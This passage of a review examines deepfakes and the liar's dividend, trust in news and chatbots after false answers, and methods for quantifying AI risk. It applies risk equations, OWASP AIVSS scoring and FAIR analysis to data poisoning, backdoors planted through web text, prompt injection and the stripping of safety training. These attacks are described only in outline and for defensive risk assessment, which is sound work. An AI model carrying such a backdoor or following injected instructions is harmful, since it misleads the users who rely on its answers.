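Labels online probably work less well than these warnings. Spearing and colleagues showed each warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, whereas people can easily overlook a small label in a feed. Platforms have also often failed to add labels in tests. The IPIE synthesis found that labels reduced credibility modestly on average, but results varied widely. Corrections that people read before seeing the falsehood had more consistent effects, which were small to moderate.

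Fact-checks seem to have similar limits. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians and fact-checks repaired only part of the damage. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) gives a more hopeful description, calling the harm "reducible" through journalists' fact-checks. The two findings are compatible, since a fact-check can reduce the damage without fully undoing it.

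### The liar's dividend

People can also use the existence of deepfakes to escape blame for things they really did. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend. For example, the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were authentic.

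Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested whether such claims work in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four politicians made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each statement changed support for the politician, compared with no statement. The figures for written reports combine four experiments.

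| Politician's claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | +0.17 SD | No significant effect in 2021 or 2022 |
| Opponents are behind the story | +0.21 SD | No significant effect in 2021; +0.14 SD in 2022 |

These effects are modest, but a politician gets them from a single false statement. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a claim that the story was misinformation. The claims worked on supporters of the other party as well as the politician's own.

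The weaker results for video suggest that people find it harder to dismiss what they have seen for themselves. The wording may also have contributed, because the politician only denied the story after a text report but made the bolder claim after a video that it was a deepfake. The experiments also predate today's video generators, and such claims may become easier to believe as more people learn how realistic fakes have become.

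Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, mostly students recruited through German-language sites, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

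This difference is much larger than any that Schiff and colleagues found, but it measures something else, because this experiment compared the lie with an apology in which the politician in effect admitted the incident. Nobody saw the clip without a response, so the experiment cannot show how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt. The researchers also estimate that only 0.20 of the 1.22 points came through believing that the video was fake.

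Schiff and colleagues also compared claims of misinformation with apologies, but for text. The claims produced 0.10 SD more support than an apology, but did not do significantly better than a denial that did not mention misinformation. Much of the liar's dividend may therefore come from simply denying an accusation, an advantage politicians had long before deepfakes.

People may dismiss a real video as fake even if the politician in it hasn't denied it. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* reports that participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when they showed a politician from the participants' own party in a scandal.

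Neither set of liar's dividend experiments found that a politician's false claim reduced trust in the media compared with silence. The German experiment also found no reduction compared with an apology, but Schiff and colleagues found trust 0.12 SD lower after a claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporting was right. Trust was already low in their samples, where only 23–33% of people who saw no response said they trusted the media. A single claim may not have been able to lower it much further, and the experiments did not test the effect of hearing such claims for years.

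### When people trust a newspaper less and read it more

What people say about trust in surveys can differ from what they do. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) measured both among readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper where one of the four researchers works.

In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The control quiz used similar news pictures and asked where they were taken. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, compared with 88% of the control questions, so most people who took the AI quiz learned how easily a fake could fool them.

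People who took the AI quiz were 0.31 SD more worried about disinformation. They also trusted every news source in the survey slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Trust in the newspaper fell by 0.019 points, from about 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3. The fall is statistically clear only because the sample was so large.

Their behaviour changed in the opposite direction. The researchers could match about 6,000 participants to records of their visits and subscriptions. Over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site about 2.5% more than the control group. The extra visits faded within weeks, but a difference in subscriptions grew. After five months, roughly 3% of the AI-quiz group had cancelled, compared with 4% of the control group, an estimated difference of 1.2 percentage points (95% range 0.3 to 2.1).

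Campante and colleagues explain this by comparing how much readers trust different sources. Suppose a reader thinks that the newspaper gets 95% of its stories right and social media gets 70% right. After the quiz, the reader lowers these estimates to 93% and 60%. Trust in the newspaper has fallen, but its advantage over social media has grown from 25 points to 33, so the reader has more reason to pay for it. A survey would then show lower trust in the newspaper even as its subscriptions rose.

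The survey answers support this explanation only weakly. Trust fell by 0.047 points for Instagram and 0.031 for X, both larger drops than for the newspaper, but by only 0.020 for TikTok. Readers had initially rated TikTok at about 0.25 out of 3, so its rating had little room to fall.

The AI quiz was also much harder than the control quiz, and a difficult quiz might affect people regardless of its subject. But control participants who found their quiz hard were no more likely to visit the site or keep their subscriptions than those who found it easy. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers did not assign difficulty at random.

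In February 2026, a follow-up survey of a different sample found no remaining difference in worry or trust between the two groups. So the brief quiz about fakes had no visible lasting effect on attitudes, though it seems to have kept some readers subscribed. Nearly all of these people already paid for a newspaper they trusted highly. Someone who distrusts all newspapers might respond to the quiz by giving up on the news.

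### Trust in chatbots after a wrong answer

The newspaper result doesn't directly apply to chatbots. The Süddeutsche Zeitung gained because readers saw it as protection against fakes from elsewhere. A chatbot that repeats a planted claim is itself the source of the false answer, so its users may turn to a search engine or a newspaper instead. Or they may keep using the chatbot because it is quick and most of its answers seem fine.

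Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers warned people that generative AI can make errors. The warning alone did not reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article, but it made a later correction more effective, and the warning and correction together eliminated that influence. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research in which warnings had no significant effect on how far people followed a language model's moral advice. They also cite a study in which labelling content as AI-generated made people believe it less but hardly changed how likely they said they were to engage with it.

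None of those participants had found out that a chatbot had misled them personally, which might affect them much more than a general warning. People may also respond differently to manipulation than to an ordinary mistake. They might forgive the chatbot because an outsider caused the error, or trust it less because that could happen again. To test this, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same wrong answer and vary only the explanation of what caused it.

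For users, the best response to a poisoned answer is seldom to distrust everything the chatbot writes. If someone has planted a falsehood about one medicine, people should doubt answers about that medicine and keep using the correct ones on other subjects. Discernment can measure this too:

discernment in reliance = share of correct answers people act on − share of wrong answers people act on

A user who stops acting on any answers has a discernment of zero, the same as one who acts on all of them.

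#### Poisoning that users never notice

A poisoned answer can change trust only if somebody finds out. Users of AI search seldom check the sources, so many people who receive a planted claim will never learn that it was false. They would keep relying on the chatbot, and a survey would show no loss of trust. Stable trust is a bad sign in such a case, because people keep acting on false answers.

The loss of trust after a poisoning incident may depend more on news coverage than on how many people received the false answer. Far more people probably read about DuckDuckGo's false report of Trump's death than saw the AI summary. The published accounts of that case describe the error and the correction but do not show whether people then used the tool less. The audits of Russian and Chinese propaganda do not show this either, because their testers were checking answers, not seeking advice for themselves.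 These cases therefore cannot show whether poisoning makes people rely on chatbots more or less.

#### Why a survey after a scandal is weak evidence

A survey alone might not show how the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 affected people's trust. Even if it found that trust in Grok fell that month, other news about AI could have lowered trust in every chatbot, or an existing decline could have continued.

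Comparing Grok with other chatbots would remove some of these influences:

estimated effect = change in trust in Grok − change in trust in other chatbots

If trust in Grok fell from 40% to 30% after the scandal while trust in other chatbots fell from 50% to 46%, the scandal's estimated effect would be a drop of 6 percentage points, which is Grok's 10-point drop minus the 4-point drop for the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that trust in all the chatbots would have changed by the same amount without the scandal. It underestimates the damage to Grok if the scandal also reduced trust in its competitors.

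The group being surveyed may change too. Suppose 60 of 100 Grok users trust it, and 20 of the other 40 stop using it. The next survey of users would find that 60 of 80, or 75%, trust it. Trust would seem to have risen by 15 points although nobody had changed their mind. This is a realistic concern with Grok because X's paywall on image generation changed who was using it. Researchers can avoid the problem by questioning the same people before and after, including those who leave.

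Small samples add noise. If two surveys each question 1,000 different people and about half of them trust a chatbot, chance alone can move the result by about 4 points either way. If only 100 people in each survey use Grok, chance can move the result for Grok users by about 14 points.

The wording of the survey question also matters. The scandal was about how people could use Grok to alter photographs, and had little to do with whether its answers were true. Someone appalled by the images could say in a survey that they no longer trust Grok and still believe its answers about the news.

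## How are these measurements turned into an estimate of risk?

Risk analysts combine how often a harmful event happens with how much damage it does each time. Laboratory studies of poisoning have examined in detail how likely an attack is to work, which is one part of this calculation. Hardly anyone has measured how often people attempt such attacks or how much damage a successful one does.

### The basic equation

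An attack has to pass several stages, so the usual model multiplies them:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance the material gets in × chance it works × chance it survives defences × loss per success

"Expected" means the average over many imagined years under the same conditions. Each probability applies only to attacks that passed the previous stage. An analyst who forgets this can count one obstacle twice, for instance by starting with the success rate for a finished chatbot and then lowering it for safety training, which that rate already includes.

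The example below concerns a backdoor that someone plants in an AI agent through web text. All the values are fictional.

| Factor | Fictional value | Real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | Almost none |
| Chance that enough poisoned documents reach the training data | 10% | A little research on crawling and filtering |
| Chance that they plant a backdoor that someone then triggers | 30% | Many experiments on planting, little data on how often triggers come up |
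| Chance that the backdoor survives later training and safeguards | 10% | Mixed results for training, very little for safeguards |
| Loss per success | $5 million | Almost none |

20 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.10 × $5 million = $300,000 a year

These values imply 0.06 successful attacks a year, or one about every 17 years. About 94% of years would cost nothing and nearly all the others would cost $5 million, so no single year would cost the average of $300,000.

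The attack success rate (ASR) provides only part of the information needed for the third row, because it doesn't measure how often the trigger appears. A certified defence can rule out a particular harmful output, but only if the amount of poisoned data doesn't exceed a set limit.

The number of attempts is harder to pin down. Carlini and colleagues found no malicious use of expired domains in the datasets they checked, but finding no attacks doesn't mean there were none. If attacks happen at random at a steady rate and nobody has detected one, then

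95% upper limit on attacks per year ≈ 3 ÷ (years of watching × share of attacks that someone would detect)

Three years of monitoring that would catch every attack gives a limit of one attack a year. If the monitoring would catch only a tenth of attacks, the limit is ten a year.

### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose the analyst's 90% range for each of the five factors spans a factor of ten. The estimate of 20 attempts, for example, would have a 90% range of about 6 to 63. Suppose also that the five errors are independent and that each factor is log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve.

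Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms. The variances of the logarithms add too, so the width of the range on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of factors:

span of the product's 90% range = 10^√5 ≈ 170

The range runs from about $23,000 to $3.9 million, with a middle value of $300,000. Multiplying the five lowest values together, and then the five highest, would make the top of the range 100,000 times the bottom. That is far too wide if the errors are independent, because all five would have to be wrong in the same direction.

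The range is also lopsided, because the high values pull the average up to about $1 million, more than three times the middle value. An analyst who multiplies five reasonable middle guesses will therefore underestimate the average loss.

Better measurements of one factor, such as ASR, can't make up for uncertainty about another, such as how many people attempt attacks. If researchers learned the exact chance that an attack works, the span would fall from about 170 to 100. If the number of attempts were uncertain by a factor of 1,000, which may be more realistic, the same knowledge would reduce the span only from about 4,000 to 2,900.

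### The same chain for deepfake fraud

A similar equation describes fraudsters who use a cloned voice to ask a company's employees for money:

expected annual loss = calls per year × chance of reaching someone who can pay × chance that person believes the caller × chance the payment passes the company's checks × amount lost

With fictional values of 12 calls, 50%, 20%, 10% and $400,000, the expected loss is $48,000 a year.

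Such attempts are common enough for security companies to log them, and victims report some of their losses. A bank that keeps good records can therefore skip the three probabilities and multiply the number of successful frauds by the average loss. If the 90% range for each of these spans a factor of three, the range for their product spans a factor of only about five.

This shortcut depends on complete records, and most of the deepfake incidents on Resemble AI's list have no disclosed loss. Missing a single rare, large fraud can also make the estimate far too low. Suppose 99 frauds cost $50,000 each and one costs $25 million. The average is about $300,000, but a bank whose records missed the large one would estimate $50,000.

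### Why the published figures don't fit on one scale

In a May 2026 review of threats from generative AI, Zhang and colleagues give a headline figure for each kind of threat. The table shows six of these figures and the kind of quantity each represents.

| Threat | Figure | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 250 samples | Material an attacker needs |
| Backdoors | More than 90% ASR | Chance of success when the trigger is present |
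| Tampering with a downloaded model | Less than $200 | Attacker's cost of removing safety training |
| Hidden instructions in an agent's tools | 72.8% ASR | Success against one model in one benchmark |
| Non-consensual imagery | 440,000 reports in half a year | Number of reports |
| Deepfake fraud | $25 million | Victim's loss in one incident |

According to the caption, figures should not be compared across categories. A smaller number indicates a worse problem for data poisoning but a milder one for non-consensual imagery. Two figures are in dollars, but one is what an attacker pays and the other is what a victim lost. The two success rates come from different attacks on different models, so they don't show which attack is more dangerous in practice.

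Most of these figures could inform one factor in a risk equation, but they describe different threats. Multiplying the 90% attack success rate by the $25 million loss would combine a laboratory backdoor with an unrelated fraud. To compare the threats, an analyst would have to estimate all the missing factors for each one.

### Severity scores

One way around the missing data is to score how serious a weakness is without estimating how often anyone will exploit it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, is developing such a system for AI agents, called AIVSS. OWASP starts from a score between 0 and 10 in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use for ordinary software. An assessor then rates the agent on ten features, such as how freely it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps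 memories between sessions. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The calculation is

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

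Suppose a poisoned document can make an agent run commands. The weakness has a CVSS score of 6, the agent's features add up to 7, and researchers have demonstrated the attack. The uplift is 4 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 2.7. Without defences the final score is 8.7, which OWASP classes as high. With strong defences it is 5.8, or medium.

The resulting score is for prioritizing repairs and can't replace a factor in the risk equation. A score of 8 doesn't mean twice the expected harm of a score of 4. OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat all scores in the same band as equal, so 7.0 ranks the same as 8.9 but above 6.9.

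The mitigation factor also limits how much a defence can lower the score. Strong defences have a factor of 0.67, so even one that stopped 99.9% of attacks would lower the score by only a third. A weakness with strong defences therefore scores at most 6.7 and can never rank above medium, however much damage the remaining attacks might do. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and explains that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour.

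The CVSS score at the start of the calculation also depends on judgement. When NIST evaluated an earlier version of the CVSS equation in a 2022 draft, it tested how well the equation matched the opinions of the experts who maintain it. Agreement with those experts would not show that the scores predict losses.

### Loss-based analysis

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating losses from security failures, usually in money. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". It divides frequency into how often somebody acts against the organisation and how likely each action is to cause a loss. In the poisoning example, there are 20 attempts, and the three probabilities combine to give each attempt a 0.3% chance of causing a loss.

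An analyst can divide these further. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers have an opportunity to act and how likely they are to take it, given the effort, risk and expected gain. The chance of a loss depends on how the attackers' abilities compare with the organisation's defences. The standard doesn't require this detail, so a bank with good fraud records can work directly from the number of losses.

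The loss per event has a direct and an indirect part:

loss = direct loss + chance of indirect loss × size of indirect loss

Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives out advice that an attacker planted. Investigating and repairing the system costs $200,000. There is also a 20% chance that the hospital loses another $3 million to lawsuits and departing patients. The average loss per incident is then $800,000, and three-quarters of it comes from how people react to the incident.

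Analysts usually enter a range for each factor and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) lists several ways to present the results, including the full distribution, the average and the chance of exceeding a given loss. For rare events, the last is often the most useful. In the poisoning example, a manager can do more with "a 6% chance of losing $5 million or more next year" than with "$300,000 a year".

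FAIR's main weakness for this subject is that it measures loss from the organisation's point of view. Its six categories are lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, reputation damage and lost competitive advantage. If a patient is harmed by following the planted advice, the hospital's estimate includes that harm only as what the hospital pays or loses as a result. If the patient never finds out why the treatment failed, the hospital may record no loss. Analysts can also use FAIR for non-financial harm, but they have to decide to include it.

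### Scenario models

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, proposes a more detailed approach for cases with little data. An analyst picks specific scenarios, breaks each into steps, estimates the risk without AI, and then asks experts how much AI would change each step.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In all nine, the attackers use AI as a tool, and none involves poisoning. Each model has four main factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. An attacker must complete every step to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each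 step. With ten steps and a 90% chance at each, an attack would succeed about 35% of the time.

Nine security experts estimated the factors for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. They each gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then estimated again. They repeated this for AI systems of increasing ability, which the researchers described by the hardest hacking task each system could solve. For the other scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts.

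The researchers linked the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. The AI's score on hacking tests feeds into the chance of success at each step and the other factors. For probabilities, they used distributions that stop at 100%, unlike a log-normal. In each round of the simulation, they took all the values from one expert to keep that person's consistently high or low estimates together. The output is a distribution of annual losses in dollars.

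In seven of the nine scenarios, the models showed more risk with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. In the other two, they showed less. The researchers suspect that this came partly from the way the AI estimated ranges. The average of the distribution they used for quantities is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely number of attacks is 2, with a range of 1–21 and an average of 5. If an estimator keeps the 2 but narrows the range to 1–3, the average falls to 2 and the estimated risk drops by 60%.

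Human and simulated experts also disagreed about the total. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be about 1/37 as large. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts in some cases expected an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

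Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. An analyst could adapt their method to poisoning by swapping the hacking steps for publishing, crawling, filtering, training and triggering. The measured effects of different numbers of poisoned samples could then replace scores on hacking tests, which would be of little use. The SaferAI team does not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, and a gradual loss of trust in the news would probably be one.

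### What official frameworks require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. OWASP explains how its scores fit into each. Under Govern, the organisation decides who is responsible for scoring. Under Map, it identifies the system's weaknesses, and under Measure, it tests and evaluates them. Under Manage, it decides whether to keep using the system, limit its features or withdraw it.

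The framework doesn't produce a numerical estimate of risk because its functions describe a process. They don't include a risk equation or a maximum acceptable loss, so each organisation has to choose its own measures and limits. Two hospitals could follow the process for the same chatbot and reach different decisions about whether to keep using it.

According to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act covers four kinds of systemic risk from general-purpose models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Poisoning is not one of the four, although a backdoor could contribute to several of them. A risk assessment with only those four headings could therefore lack a separate estimate for poisoning.

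The leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, such as how much it could help a hacker, but the SaferAI team points out that they set none for risk itself. Capability tests are also a poor way to find backdoors. Aviation regulators, by contrast, limit how often the event they want to prevent can happen. In the United States, a failure that would stop a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours. A developer could not show by testing alone that backdoor failures were that rare. By the rule of three, it would take about 3 billion tests without a failure, and the tests would have to include the right triggers.

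### Objections to putting a number on the risk

Attackers adapt, so the other factors in the equation don't stay fixed when a defender changes one. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files, which now increasingly just steals them. A company that had estimated its risk from encryption would need a new model. In the poisoning example, a safeguard that stops nine out of ten working backdoors would cut the risk by 90% if nothing else changed, but by only 70% if attackers responded by trying three times as often.

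Past incidents can also be a poor guide to future ones. For its 2026 list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models, OWASP (2026) compared experts' votes with records of thousands of real incidents. The votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, according to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt injection, in which text that a model reads changes its behaviour, came first. It would not have made the list on incident numbers alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases.

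That explanation is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with experts overrating the risk. The incident records aren't enough to tell which is correct because they don't include the attacks that defences stopped. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the experts' assessments but near the top in the incident data.

Data and model poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth because excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system too much power to act, rose from sixth to third. This also pushed supply-chain risks from third to fourth. A ranking can't show whether the risk from poisoning itself rose or fell.

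Experts may also share the same mistakes. The span of 170 was calculated as if the errors were independent. If the errors in every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same experts overestimate attackers at every stage, the span would be about 7,500. Asking more people doesn't help if they have all read the same few studies. Simulated experts are a particular concern, since five characters played by one model may agree because of their shared training.

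A single total also does not show who is harmed. A fraud that takes $3 from each of 100,000 people has the same total as one that takes $300,000 from a single pensioner. Murray and colleagues convert all harm to dollars for simplicity, but acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm. For non-consensual deepfakes, this conversion would leave out most of what matters. An analyst can report the number of victims, the kind of harm and the financial loss separately, but someone then has to judge how to weigh them.

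These objections are a stronger argument against treating the total as a forecast than against writing the estimate down, because people who call a risk "significant" also assume numbers but don't state them. If one analyst estimates $100,000 a year and another $3 million, they can compare their factors and may find that nearly all of the difference comes from the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues add that a specific prediction can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that damage will increase tenfold and it stays the same, the model's makers know they have to revise it.

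An estimate can also rank defences when the total risk is very uncertain. Suppose a better filter would halve the chance that enough poisoned documents get into the training data, and checking an agent's commands would make a backdoor 90% less likely to survive. The filter would leave 50% of the original risk and the checks 10%, whatever the number of attempts or the loss per success. The ranking still depends on the two estimated effects. A filter that removes half of an attacker's documents may not reduce the risk if enough remain.

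An organisation does need the total to decide whether to pay for the better defence. In the poisoning example, if the command checks cost $200,000 a year, they would save about $20,000 a year at the bottom of the range and $3.5 million at the top.
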